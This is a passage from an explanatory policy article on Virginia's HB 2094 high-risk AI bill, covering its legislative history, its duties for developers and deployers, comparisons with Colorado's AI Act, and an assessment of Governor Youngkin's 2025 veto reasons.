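# Governor Youngkin's 2025 veto of Virginia's high-risk AI bill, HB 2094

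## Where did HB 2094 come from, and how did it pass?

House Bill 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, was a bill on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Virginia's General Assembly passed it on February 20, 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24. Before the veto, the law firm WilmerHale noted in *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* (2025) that his signature would make Virginia the second state, after Colorado, with a comprehensive law on discrimination by such AI systems.

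When an AI system decides on a job application, the employer has usually licensed software whose maker fitted a statistical model to the records of past applicants. The software scores each new résumé, and the employer interviews only the people with the highest scores or lets the software send out the rejections. Landlords can use similar scores to screen tenants, and lenders can use them to approve or refuse credit. Some firms have a person read the score alongside the rest of the file, while others rely on the score alone.

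The concern about discrimination starts with the data an AI system learns from. Palissery (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), gave the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which every dog is a golden retriever. Shown a corgi, the program labels it a cat because of its pointed ears. A real skin-cancer detector similarly learned to associate rulers with cancer, because the malignant growths in its training photographs typically had a ruler beside them. A program trained on hiring records can screen out the kinds of people an employer rarely hired before in the same way. This can happen without anyone intending it, and even when the data omit race and disability, because a ZIP code or a gap in employment can stand in for them.

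Palissery also listed cases of actual harm, including bias against disabled people in hiring, language models that made racist judgments about people from their dialect, and algorithms that denied health insurance claims without a physician's review. These cases came from research and journalism outside Virginia. Palissery discussed only one Virginia scoring tool, which assesses defendants before trial, and a recent validation study of it, using Californian data, indicated no racially discriminatory outcomes. The report's case for regulation therefore rested more on harm shown elsewhere, and on how such systems can cause it, than on any record of Virginians being wrongly turned away.

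HB 2094 would have placed duties on two kinds of company. A developer builds or substantially modifies a high-risk AI system and makes it available to others in Virginia, and a deployer uses one there to make consequential decisions. A firm that sells a résumé-scoring program is a developer, and a hospital that picks nurses with it is a deployer. Their duties differ because the seller knows how it built and tested the program, while the hospital knows whom it is judging and how it uses the scores. The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025), treats a decision as consequential if it has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a person gets employment, housing, a loan, health care, education, insurance or another listed good. A system is high-risk if its specific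 purpose is to make such a decision autonomously or to be a substantial factor in one. The bill aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, defined as the use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, people because of a protected characteristic such as race, age or disability.

### Colorado's law and Virginia's own study

Much of this vocabulary also appears in the Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205, which became law in May 2024. As enacted, according to Palissery's summary, it requires developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Developers must give deployers documentation on a system's purpose, training data, limits and testing, and must post a public statement about the risks. Deployers must run a risk-management program, carry out an impact assessment before use and every year after, and tell people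 when a high-risk system is part of a decision about them. Someone who gets an adverse decision can correct wrong data and appeal to a human reviewer. Developers and deployers must report any discrimination they discover to the state attorney general, who alone can enforce the law. When Virginia's legislature voted, the Colorado law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025).

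*Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation*, from another firm, Greenberg Traurig, described HB 2094 as closely modeled on Colorado's act, though narrower. *Virginia Moves Legislative Framework for High-Risk AI Systems*, from MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, counted 17 bills of this kind in 10 states and traced them to the Colorado act and a Connecticut bill, SB 2.

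HB 2094 borrowed from Colorado's law, but Virginia had drafted a similar bill before that law existed. Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat from Manassas and a former technology attorney, sponsored a High-risk Artificial Intelligence Developer Act in the 2024 session. The House technology committee proposed its version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 747* (2024) on February 5, three months before Colorado's governor signed SB 24-205. That version already had the main parts of HB 2094: disclosures from developer to deployer, impact assessments before use, notice to the people affected, and enforcement by the attorney general. The state estimated that enforcement would cost $559,708 a year, for two attorneys, an investigator and a paralegal. The bill did not pass, and the legislature referred it to JCOTS, a standing body of delegates and senators that studies technology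 policy and recommends bills.

JCOTS had a second AI assignment that year. Senator Lashrecse Aird, a Democrat from Petersburg, had proposed rules for AI in state and local government, and her colleagues turned the proposal into an order for a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 678* (2024) directed JCOTS to examine the use of AI by public bodies and the case for a permanent AI commission. Although the order did not cover private companies, the JCOTS subcommittee on AI, whose members included Maldonado and Aird, took up the private sector too. On September 16, 2024, it reviewed draft bills for both sectors, and the Virginia Association of Counties (VACo) testified about its concerns over compliance costs and the loss of local control.

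The commission's report followed in November. It offered the legislature four options:

- write into law the AI policy that the state's IT agency had issued for executive agencies in June 2024, after an executive order from Youngkin
- set up an advisory committee on AI
- regulate the use of AI by private and public entities
- require companies to get people's consent before collecting their data, where Virginia law let people opt out afterwards

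HB 2094 grew out of the option to regulate private and public use. For this option, Palissery suggested a risk-based approach that would leave spell-checkers and spam filters alone but require human oversight of, say, an algorithm that determines who receives public benefits. The report cited Maldonado's and Aird's 2024 bills as earlier attempts. Its wording was mild (the legislature "may wish to consider" each option), and it contained no bill text. Palissery was not a complete outsider, having spent the summer of 2024 as a fellow with Aird. Still, the report gave the sponsors a commission's backing, as Virginia Mercury's *These bills would regulate high-risk artificial intelligence use in Virginia* (2025) reported when the session opened.

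### The companion bills on government use

The sponsors introduced separate bills for the private and public sectors. HB 2094 covered businesses, and its definition of "person" excluded governments. Delegate Bonita Anthony, a Democrat, sponsored the House bill on public bodies, HB 2046, and Aird sponsored a Senate bill on the same subject, SB 1214.

Anthony's bill passed the House on February 4 by 51 to 47, the same count as HB 2094 that day. It then did far better in the Senate than HB 2094, clearing two committees by 15–0 and 14–0. But the full Senate put off the vote day after day, and the bill died on February 22 without one, according to VPAP's *High-risk artificial intelligence; development, deployment, and use by public bodies, report* (2025). SB 1214 did not become law either. Two Senate committees rewrote it, on January 24 and January 30, and LegiPlex's *Virginia Senate Bill SB1214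 Compare Versions* (2025) shows the drafts side by side. Only the more contested business bill, HB 2094, went to the governor.

### Passage

Maldonado filed HB 2094 on January 7, 2025, ahead of the session. The Virginia Public Access Project, a nonpartisan tracker of state politics, gives the roll calls in VPAP's *HB2094* (2025):

| Date (2025) | Body | Yes–no |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 | House technology subcommittee | 6–4 |
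| January 27 | House Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee | 12–10 |
| January 31 | House Appropriations Committee | 12–10 |
| February 4 | Full House | 51–47 |
| February 12 | Senate General Laws and Technology Committee | 9–3, with 3 abstentions |
| February 14 | Senate Finance and Appropriations Committee | 9–4 |
| February 19 | Full Senate | 21–19 |
| February 20 | Full House, on the Senate's text | 52–46 |

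Democrats held 51 of the 100 seats in the House that winter and 21 of the 40 in the Senate, so the first vote in each chamber fits a party-line split almost exactly. At least one Republican must have voted for the final text on February 20, when it received 52 votes in the House. The bill's margins were narrow until it reached the Senate's committees, which approved it comfortably, but one changed vote on the Senate floor would have produced a tie.

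### What the committees changed

Three committees each replaced the bill's whole text, a step legislators call a substitute. On February 3, the House rejected its technology committee's January 27 substitute in favor of the Appropriations Committee's January 31 version, then added amendments from Maldonado. The Senate technology committee wrote its own substitute on February 12, and both chambers passed that version.

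The change with the widest effect was the removal of "the cost or terms" from the decisions the bill covered. The introduced text of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025) covered decisions on whether a person gets a loan, a home or a job, and on the cost or terms of each. The January 27 substitute for *House Bill No. 2094* dropped those words, and the Senate's text did not restore them. The bill would still have covered a system that refuses a mortgage, but probably not one that grants the mortgage at a higher interest rate, although lending discrimination can take that form. The same substitute changed "employment" to "access to employment", which suggests a focus on hiring rather than pay and conditions.

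The exemption for banks also became much easier to meet. Under the introduced bill, a bank or credit union would have counted as compliant only if its regulators' rules on high-risk AI were at least as strict as the bill's and required it to audit its systems regularly and mitigate any discrimination. The January 27 substitute removed these conditions. A bank now only had to be under a regulator with some published guidance or regulation on high-risk AI, and the same applied to mortgage lenders. By February 12 the exemption also covered banks' service providers. Removing the conditions left a sentence that breaks off after the words "and such guidance or regulations", and the fragment remains in AGORA's copy of the later text.

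The other large change limited the rights of people who received adverse decisions. Both January versions gave them all a statement of the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal. In the Virginia General Assembly's February 12 draft, these rights applied only if the decision drew on personal data beyond what the person had provided directly. If a program rejected an applicant based only on her application form, she would have had no right to an explanation under the bill. This was probably the most common case, at least in hiring.

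Legislators dropped several provisions entirely. The introduced bill had also regulated distributors, who would have had to withdraw a non-compliant system from the market immediately, and integrators, who build someone else's AI into their own software. The provisions on distributors were gone by January 27 and those on integrators by February 12. A shorter-lived audit provision in the January 27 text would have required a deployer seeking the law's presumption of reasonable care to have an outside party from the attorney general's list conduct bias and governance audits of the system. The Senate's draft omitted that provision.

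Some edits made the bill stricter for business. The introduced bill required only documentation and labeling from developers, while later versions added a general duty of care, which the Senate then limited to a system's "intended and contracted uses". The bill's tightest limit was in Maldonado's original draft and never changed. An AI output could bring a system under the bill only if it was the "principal basis" of a decision, which the text defines as a decision made without human review or without meaningful human consideration. Overall, the bill that passed was narrower than the one she filed, and most of the narrowing came before the final vote in either chamber was certain.

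### On the governor's desk

Virginia was the first state to pass a bill of this kind in 2025, as Andrews reported in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*. The legislature sent the bill to Youngkin on March 11. He could sign it, veto it, or return it with amendments, as the law firm Baker Botts explained in *Virginia Legislature Passes First AI Bill of 2025, Now Awaits Governor’s Approval* (2025). A veto would almost certainly be final, since an override takes two-thirds of each chamber and the bill had won barely half. If he did nothing by 11:59 p.m. on March 24, the bill would become law without his signature and take effect on July 1, 2026.

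## What would the bill have required, and of whom?

The text sent to Youngkin, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), placed duties only on developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems. A company would therefore first have had to work out whether its software was high-risk, which depended on three definitions, each relying on the next.

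### Which systems the bill covered

Under the bill, a system was high-risk only if it was "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision on its own or to be a substantial factor in one. An AI output was a substantial factor only if it could alter the outcome and was the principal basis of the decision. "Principal basis" meant using the output to decide without "human review, oversight, involvement, or intervention" or "meaningful consideration by a human". These three definitions are circular because the definition of principal basis refers back to the output of a high-risk AI system. A court would have had to overlook that reference to apply them.

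Law firms that summarized the bill agreed that this test was harder to meet than Colorado's. Greenberg Traurig described the covered systems as ones that "operate without human oversight". On this reading, the bill would not apply to a company if an employee reviewed the output before the decision. Ordinary grammar supports this reading, since a decision made without human review or meaningful consideration has neither.

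The other reading treats the two phrases as alternatives, so the absence of either is enough, and rubber-stamped decisions would be covered. A clerk who confirms every rejection without opening the file is involved in each decision but gives none of them meaningful consideration. Courts usually prefer a reading that gives every word some effect. That counts against the first reading, under which "meaningful" has no effect because a decision that no human touched automatically lacks meaningful consideration. But it also counts against the second, because if a lack of meaningful consideration is enough by itself, the words about review and oversight add nothing.

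Other parts of the bill offer support for both readings. Under its last section, courts would have had to read consumer protections broadly and exemptions narrowly, which favors covering systems whose outputs people merely rubber-stamp, although a company could reply that a definition is neither. But the bill excludes any system intended for a "preparatory task" to an assessment relevant to a consequential decision, which suggests legislators wanted to exclude software that only informs a human decision. Greenberg Traurig itself wrote "without meaningful human oversight" elsewhere in the same alert. The wider reading is plausible, but the attorney general would have had to persuade a court to adopt it, and a company with any employee in the process would have had a respectable defense.

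The words "specifically intended" narrow the bill's scope further. Alston & Bird read them to mean that a system could fall outside the bill if its developer did not intend it for a high-risk purpose, even if a deployer used it for one. Consumer Reports (2025), a consumer advocacy nonprofit, warned senators that the same wording in an earlier draft could let a developer escape the law by marketing its tool as "assisting" in decisions. Companies would also have judged for themselves whether they met the test, and any that decided they did not would have had nothing to disclose. Consumer Reports pointed to New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, which uses similar language. Researchers at Cornell found very low compliance with that law and attributed it partly to the definition.

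Colorado's test, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), was much wider. It treated an AI output as a substantial factor if the output "assists in making" a consequential decision and could alter the outcome. The test depended on how a company used the system, regardless of what its maker intended. If a recruiter read a résumé score alongside the rest of the file, Colorado's act would have covered the software, but HB 2094 probably would not have. Colorado's act never took effect because the state repealed and replaced it in May 2026, weeks before its postponed start date (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced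 by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### Job applicants and employees

HB 2094 lists "access to employment" among its consequential decisions. But a decision is consequential only if it affects a consumer, and the bill's definition of "consumer" excludes anyone acting in a "commercial or employment context". On a quick reading, the definition seems to exclude the employment decisions that the list includes, and WilmerHale described it as a carve-out for employers using AI.

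The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins offered a way to reconcile them. A job applicant is acting for herself rather than for a business, so she is still a consumer, and the bill would have covered the software that screens her. Once hired, she acts as an employee and probably loses that status. Her employer could then have used AI to score her productivity or choose whom to dismiss without any duty under the bill. This is the better reading, because the opposite one would leave "access to employment" with almost nothing to cover. It also fits the bill's wording, which is narrower than the "employment or an employment opportunity" in Colorado's act. The problem did not arise in Colorado because its act defined a consumer as any resident of the state.

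The bill's list of consequential decisions included parole, probation and pardons, even though government bodies make those decisions and the bill did not apply to government bodies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig could not tell which private-sector decisions the legislature meant to cover.

### What developers had to do

A developer would have owed consumers reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Most of its specific duties concerned paperwork for its customers. Before supplying a high-risk AI system, it had to tell the deployer:

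- what the system is for, what it outputs, and how to use and monitor it
- its known limitations, including any foreseeable risk of discrimination
- how the developer had tested its performance and for discrimination
- what the developer had done to reduce those risks

The documents would have had to give the deployer enough information to complete its own impact assessment. The developer would have had 90 days to update them after a substantial modification to the system. It could have withheld trade secrets, and it would not have had to write the documents for a system that only it used. Colorado's law required more, including summaries of the training data and a public statement about the developer's high-risk systems.

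The bill would also have required some developers to mark synthetic content, meaning images, video, audio or text that AI has generated or significantly modified. Consumers had to be able to detect the marking with standard tools or ones the developer provided. Ogletree Deakins thought the provision was aimed at deepfakes. If so, it would have missed most of them, because it applied only to generative systems that were also high-risk, and a program that fabricates videos of politicians does not make decisions about loans or leases. The provision also exempted text-only content, which is what a generative system involved in such decisions would most likely produce.

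### What deployers had to do

Deployers would have owed the same reasonable care, with more to do before and after each decision. A deployer needed a risk management policy and program that named the people and procedures responsible for finding and reducing discrimination. It also had to complete an impact assessment before first using a system and again before using a significantly updated version. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, its data and outputs, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it, and the monitoring planned after launch. It also had to analyze whether the system was valid and reliable, which Colorado did not require. For a résumé scorer, that would presumably mean evidence that people with high scores do better at the job.

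The deployer would then have had to notify the people affected and explain in plain language what the system measures, how it does so and why that matters to the decision. This duty applied when the deployer used the system "to interact with a consumer". Consumer Reports noted that an apartment applicant usually deals with the landlord and never uses the software that rates her, so she might get no notice. The final text kept this wording. Colorado's law avoids the problem by tying notice to the use of a system in a decision.

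The bill would have required a deployer that made an adverse decision using outside data to tell the person the main reasons, including how far the AI contributed and where the data came from, and to let the person correct wrong data and appeal. A human would have had to be available to review the appeal if that was "technically reasonable and practicable", and the deployer could have refused an appeal that was not in the person's best interest. Colorado's act contained nearly the same exceptions but gave these rights after every adverse decision.

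### Credit for following a standard

The bill would have presumed that a developer or deployer had used reasonable care if it met the specific duties in its section, though the attorney general could have rebutted this with evidence. Colorado's act worked the same way. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Virginia’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line* called this "a bit circular", since a company that has complied hardly needs a presumption. The presumption would still have mattered to a company that had met those duties but whose system discriminated anyway.

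The second presumption was new. If a system conformed to a recognized framework, the law would have presumed that it met the bill's related requirements. The bill named the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. A deployer that already assessed its systems under the NIST framework could have claimed that it met the bill's assessment duty and had therefore used reasonable care. Conforming to "parts" of a framework would also have counted for the matching requirements. Any other nationally or internationally recognized framework would have qualified too, and for this presumption it did not have to be as strict as the bill.

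It is uncertain how much this would have helped. Both named documents mainly describe how an organization should manage AI, whereas the bill refers to systems that conform to them. The bill gave the attorney general no explicit power to write rules to settle such questions, although its text mentions "associated regulations".

### Exemptions

Some exclusions apply to whole technologies. The bill lists 19, including calculators, spreadsheets, databases and cybersecurity tools. Colorado's list is almost the same, but Colorado's law still covered a listed technology if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. HB 2094 had no such condition, which matters most for chatbots. The bill would have excluded a program that answers questions and makes recommendations in natural language as long as it had a use policy prohibiting discriminatory or unlawful content, whether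 or not the policy worked.

Other exemptions were based on existing regulation. One covered banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders, on the loose terms the committees had written. Williams Mullen's *Virginia’s High-Risk AI Developer and Deployer Act Awaits Governor’s Signature* (2025) attributed this to deference to the agencies that already oversee their use of AI. The bill also exempted insurers whose regulator could examine them for unfair discrimination, and systems a federal agency had approved or certified. Most AI systems acquired for the federal government were exempt, except those used in employment or housing decisions.

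In health care, the bill exempted AI recommendations that a doctor or other provider must take action to implement, and AI used for administration or internal improvement. A hospital that screened nurses with a scoring program might have argued that the program was exempt because hiring is administration. The telehealth clause was worded so loosely that it might have exempted any company that facilitates telehealth, whatever it used AI for.

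The broadest exemptions were also the least clear. The bill would not have restricted a company's ability to provide a service that a consumer "specifically requested", or to take steps at the consumer's request before entering a contract. Every loan or rental application is such a request. If screening the applicant counted as one of those steps, the exemption would have removed much of what the bill set out to regulate. A court would more likely have concluded that a company could process the application but had to follow the bill while doing so. The instruction to read exemptions narrowly supports that conclusion, and the company would have had to prove that an exemption applied.

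### Small firms

HB 2094 had no exemption for small firms. A property manager with three employees would have needed the same kind of risk program and impact assessment as a national chain. The bill mentioned company size only as one factor the attorney general would have had to weigh when deciding whether to give a company time to fix a violation.

Colorado's act did exempt small deployers from some duties. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the public website statement. To qualify, it could not train the system on its own data, had to keep to the uses the developer had disclosed, and had to pass on any suitable impact assessment from the developer. It still had to use reasonable care, give notice and reasons, and offer appeals. Small developers got no exemption in either state. Colorado also considered a deployer's size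 in judging whether its risk program was reasonable, a factor missing from Virginia's list.

HB 2094 would also have eased the work for small deployers in less direct ways, though these would have helped large companies just as much. Suppliers would have had to provide deployers with much of the material for an impact assessment, one assessment could have covered several similar systems, and the framework presumption would have been open to everyone.

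### Enforcement

Only the attorney general could have enforced the law, starting July 1, 2026. The office could have demanded documents if it had reasonable cause to suspect a violation, and it could have asked a court for an injunction and civil penalties. A violator would have paid up to $1,000 per violation, or between $1,000 and $10,000 if the violation was willful, plus the state's legal fees and costs. Rejected applicants could not have sued under the bill, and EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, wanted the Senate to add that right. Applicants would have kept any claims they already had under other laws, such as those on housing or employment discrimination.

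Before suing, the attorney general would have had to discuss with the company whether it could fix the violation. If so, the attorney general would have had discretion to allow 45 days for the fix. A company that found its own violation would have had a defense if it fixed the violation within 45 days, notified the attorney general with evidence that it had mitigated any harm, and otherwise complied with the law.

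The statutes differ on several other points of oversight. The Colorado penalties here come from Shook, Hardy & Bacon's comparison.

| | HB 2094 | Colorado AI Act, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat impact assessments | Before using a significant update | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification |
| Yearly check for discrimination | No | Yes, by deployers |
| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | No | Yes, within 90 days |
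| Attorney general's access to company records | For an investigation | On request |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1,000, or $10,000 if willful | $20,000, or $50,000 if the victim is elderly |

### One landlord, 200 applicants

Suppose a landlord in Richmond uses software that its developer designed to accept or reject tenants. The software calculates a score from each applicant's application, credit report and eviction records, and emails a rejection to anyone below the cutoff. Over a year it rejects 200 people, and no employee looks at any of the cases.

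The software is a high-risk AI system on either reading of "principal basis", because it decides alone and housing is on the list of consequential decisions. All 200 applicants are entitled to reasons, a chance to correct the data and an appeal, because the credit and eviction records did not come from them. The landlord has sent them only the rejection, and failing to explain it is a violation, though the rejection itself is not.

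The bill treats each violation as separate but does not define what counts as one. If a court counted one violation for each of the 200 applicants, the penalty would be up to $200,000 (200 × $1,000), or $200,000 to $2 million if the violations were willful. A court might instead count the missing explanation and the missing appeal as two violations per applicant, which would double these figures, or count the landlord's practice as a single violation with a maximum of $1,000. Ogletree Deakins expected penalties to add up quickly when a system affects many people. The attorney general could also have given the landlord 45 days to send the explanations and open the appeals. If the landlord had done so, there might have been no penalty.

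An employee might review each of the 200 cases before the rejection goes out. If she reads the files, weighs the score against the rest and sometimes overrules it, the score is no longer the principal basis on either reading, so the landlord owes the applicants nothing under the bill and faces no penalty. If she confirms all 200 rejections in an afternoon without opening a file, the result depends on the disputed "or", and the landlord owes nothing on the narrow reading but faces the same $200,000 maximum as before on the wide one. Under Colorado's 2024 act, the landlord would have owed the applicants an explanation in all three cases, because the score assisted in the decision and could have changed it.

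## Why did Youngkin veto it, and do his reasons fit the bill?

Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 on the last day he could act. His one-page message, *Governor's Veto* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025), made four objections: the bill would reduce jobs, investment and startups in Virginia; existing laws already protected consumers; its "rigid framework" could not keep up with a fast-moving industry; and its burden would fall hardest on small firms without legal compliance departments. He also cited his Executive Order 30 of 2024, on state agencies' use of AI, to show that he supported responsible governance of the technology. He did not cite any section of the bill or estimate what it would cost.

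### Jobs, investment and startups

Youngkin said his administration had helped launch 10,000 startups and added thousands of tech jobs, and he argued that the bill risked undoing this. Opponents had been making the same case for weeks. Adam Kovacevich, who heads Chamber of Progress, a coalition backed by dozens of tech companies, warned that the bill could turn Virginia "from an AI hub into a ghost town" in *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025), a Cardinal News op-ed published five days before the veto.

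The bill's text gives little reason to fear that companies would leave. A developer's duties depended on whether it supplied a system to people in Virginia, wherever it had its offices. An Ohio company selling résumé-scoring software to employers in Richmond would have had to comply, but a Richmond startup selling it only to employers in Ohio would not. Much of Virginia's tech economy also fell outside the bill, including data storage, web hosting and most AI acquired for the federal government.

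Youngkin's warning about "the availability of innovative technology" is more plausible. Some developers might have decided that selling in Virginia was not worth the paperwork, and some employers might have kept using older methods. How often this happened would have depended on the cost of compliance.

The R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, told Youngkin that the bill built on the European Union's "failed regulatory model". *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared the bill with the EU's AI Act and found that they shared several definitions but differed greatly in what they required. The EU law sets technical requirements for each high-risk system, whereas Virginia's bill regulated only the organizations that make and use them. CSIS counted 19 requirements and obligations for developers under the EU law and two under HB 2094.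 It found the bill broader in one respect, its definition of AI, which left out the EU's reference to autonomy and so could have covered simple prediction software that is decades old.

### The cost estimates

After the veto, two law firms published a cost figure that Youngkin had not used. Ogletree Deakins (2025) wrote that "industry analysts" expected the bill to cost AI developers nearly $30 million. Jackson Lewis, in the National Law Review's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025), stated the same figure as fact. Neither firm named a study or explained the calculation, and the figure's origin is unknown.

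The closest published estimate is about ten times as large. In February, Chamber of Progress calculated that compliance could cost Virginia's AI innovators $290 million, according to CIO Dive, and Kovacevich repeated that number in his op-ed. The law firms' figure of "nearly $30 million" may have come from a misplaced decimal point, which would turn $290 million into $29 million, but there is no proof of this.

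Neither CIO Dive nor Kovacevich explained how many companies the estimate counted or what each would have to buy. The estimated cost is about 17% of the $1.71 billion at which Kovacevich valued Virginia's whole AI sector. This seems high for a bill limited to decisions made without real human involvement, although many of those paying would have been landlords and employers outside the AI sector. Kovacevich also wrote that each model update would bring further costs, but the Virginia General Assembly's final text generally required companies to redo their paperwork only for a significant update or a deliberate change that created a new material risk of discrimination.

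Renee Ding, who manages a fund supporting Democratic candidates, replied in Cardinal News (2025) that the industry's figures "border on fraud", but she did not identify a specific error or offer her own estimate. In January, the Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), which opposed the bill, had estimated $10,000 to $500,000 a year for a small business and possibly more than $10 million for a large corporation. The top of the small-business range is 50 times the bottom, so a landlord would have had difficulty using it to plan.

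The state estimated only its own costs, which the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget put at $425,475 a year for three employees in the attorney general's office. The R Street Institute, a think tank, complained in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* that no state agency had studied the wider economic impact. That was a fair criticism of how the legislature handled the bill, but the lack of a study also means that no official analysis supported Youngkin's prediction of lost jobs.

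### Existing laws

Youngkin wrote that many laws already dealt with "discriminatory practices, privacy, data use, libel, and more". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had made this argument in a letter asking him to veto the bill, dated February 19, the day before its final passage. It wanted lawmakers to rely on existing law first and add rules only where that law fell short. The Chamber wrote that the General Assembly had not analyzed whether existing law had gaps, and that the bill did not fit with laws such as the Virginia Human Rights Act.

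The bill's definition of algorithmic discrimination supports the overlap argument. It included only "unlawful" treatment or impact, so any discrimination the bill covered was already illegal under some other law. After the veto, Ogletree Deakins reminded employers that they could still be liable if an AI tool produced biased hiring decisions.

However, the bill's main duties went beyond banning discrimination. A rejected tenant who never learns that software scored her may have no reason to suspect discrimination, so she may never bring a claim. HB 2094 would have made the landlord assess the software before using it and, in many cases, tell her about it, explain the rejection and offer an appeal. These duties would have helped people find and prove violations of the laws Youngkin had in mind. They still overlapped somewhat with existing law, since the bill tied the right to correct wrong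 data to Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act.

In January 2026, days before Youngkin left office, his Virginia AI Task Force set out the legal framework it preferred. Its *Commonwealth of Virginia AI Strategy* (2026) advised legislators to ask what gap existed in current law before passing anything new, and to write any new rule narrowly enough to fill only that gap. The task force preferred market incentives and voluntary industry standards, with regulation only where these were "demonstrably insufficient". But it also called disclosure one of the most effective forms of regulation, and said citizens should know "whether and how AI was used" in decisions affecting them. HB 2094 would have required much the same disclosure, at least when a system interacted with a consumer, but the task force did not propose a law to require it.

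Libel was an odd item on Youngkin's list, because HB 2094 did not deal with defamation. Maldonado's HB 2124 did, and Youngkin signed that bill the same day. According to the Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025), HB 2124 extends the law on defamation, slander and libel to synthetic content. It also makes it a misdemeanor to use such content to commit a crime involving fraud, lets the person depicted sue, and orders the attorney general to convene a study group. By signing it, Youngkin accepted that existing law sometimes needs extending to cover AI. HB 2124 is much closer than HB 2094 to what his task force later recommended, because it punishes misuse after the fact and does not make companies assess their software in advance.

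### A rigid framework

HB 2094's requirements for companies were fairly flexible. A deployer's risk program had to be reasonable in light of the "latest version" of the NIST framework, the ISO standard or a comparable one, so companies could have followed new editions without waiting for the legislature. The attorney general could also have designated other frameworks. An impact assessment had to cover a system's purpose, data and risks, which a company can describe for almost any kind of AI. CSIS considered the reliance on standards business-friendly because companies could have used industry practices to comply more simply.

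The bill was more rigid about what it covered. It listed nine kinds of covered decision and 19 excluded technologies, and only the legislature could have changed those lists. The exclusion for chatbots, for instance, might have become outdated as companies gave them more to do. But this rigidity would mostly have left new products unregulated, whereas Youngkin worried about rules that stifle them.

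The law firm Davis Polk compared Youngkin's reasoning with that of a Democrat, California Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a bill on the most powerful AI models in September 2024 and wrote that a framework for regulating AI must keep pace with the technology. Virginia would have had time to correct its law, which was not due to take effect until July 2026. Maldonado had signaled that she would keep discussing improvements until then if Youngkin signed, according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025).

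### The burden on small firms

This was Youngkin's strongest objection, because the bill had no exemption for small firms. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce contrasted it with Virginia's data privacy law, which does give them relief. CSIS found that the bill gave deployers more duties than developers, and expected most deployers to be organizations such as schools and small companies. Its example was a public school trying to implement the ISO standard, a technical document of about 50 pages. The bill didn't cover public schools, but it would probably have covered a small private school that used AI to choose its students.

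The exemptions made the burden more uneven. The Pelican Institute's *State Legislation on AI* quoted an example from the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank. An insurer that used AI to decide on home loans would probably have been exempt, but a housing association that used it to screen tenants would not, although both were already subject to oversight for discrimination. Banks and insurers, which are used to regulation, could have avoided duties that a small landlord would have had to meet.

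Small firms had one practical advantage, because the bill applied only to decisions made without real human involvement. A landlord with 30 applications a year could have avoided the bill's duties by reading them all, which would have been expensive for a company with 30,000. Small businesses also use a lot of AI that the bill did not cover. The Chamber's letter cited a finding that 98% of them use tools that are in some way AI-enabled, but HB 2094 would have imposed no duties on a business for using a spam filter or a spell-checker.

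R Street warned that lawsuits over speculative harms would strike a "crushing blow" against small businesses and startups. The bill's text contradicts this, at least for suits by customers, because only the attorney general could have enforced it.

An exemption like the one in Colorado's act would have met part of Youngkin's objection. He could have returned the bill with amendments, as Andrews noted in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* (2025). He returned 160 bills from the 2025 session with amendments and vetoed 157, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025). His choice of a veto suggests that he objected to the whole approach, not just its effect on small firms.

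### Executive Order 30

Youngkin's order required the state's IT agency to write AI standards for the executive branch and created the task force. Agencies must register each use of AI and get it approved. The task force reported that agencies were studying or using more than 120 applications by January 2026, and that a person must review the AI's output and make the final decision. The order is stricter about human review than HB 2094, which would have let a company fully automate its decisions if it met the bill's duties.

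The order applies to companies only when they supply AI to state agencies, so it does not cover a bank's decision on a loan or a private employer's choice of whom to interview. Ogletree Deakins noted that these vendors must meet the state's requirements on transparency, risk and data protection. HB 2094 excluded government bodies, so the order and the bill hardly overlapped. The order therefore did not make the bill unnecessary, though Youngkin did not quite claim that it did. The order would have been a stronger argument against HB 2046, the companion bill on public bodies, but that bill never reached him.

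According to the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025), Maldonado had already called the task force helpful but wanted legislation, with rules "that don't expire depending on who's in office". A later governor can withdraw an executive order without the legislature's consent.

### Who wanted the veto

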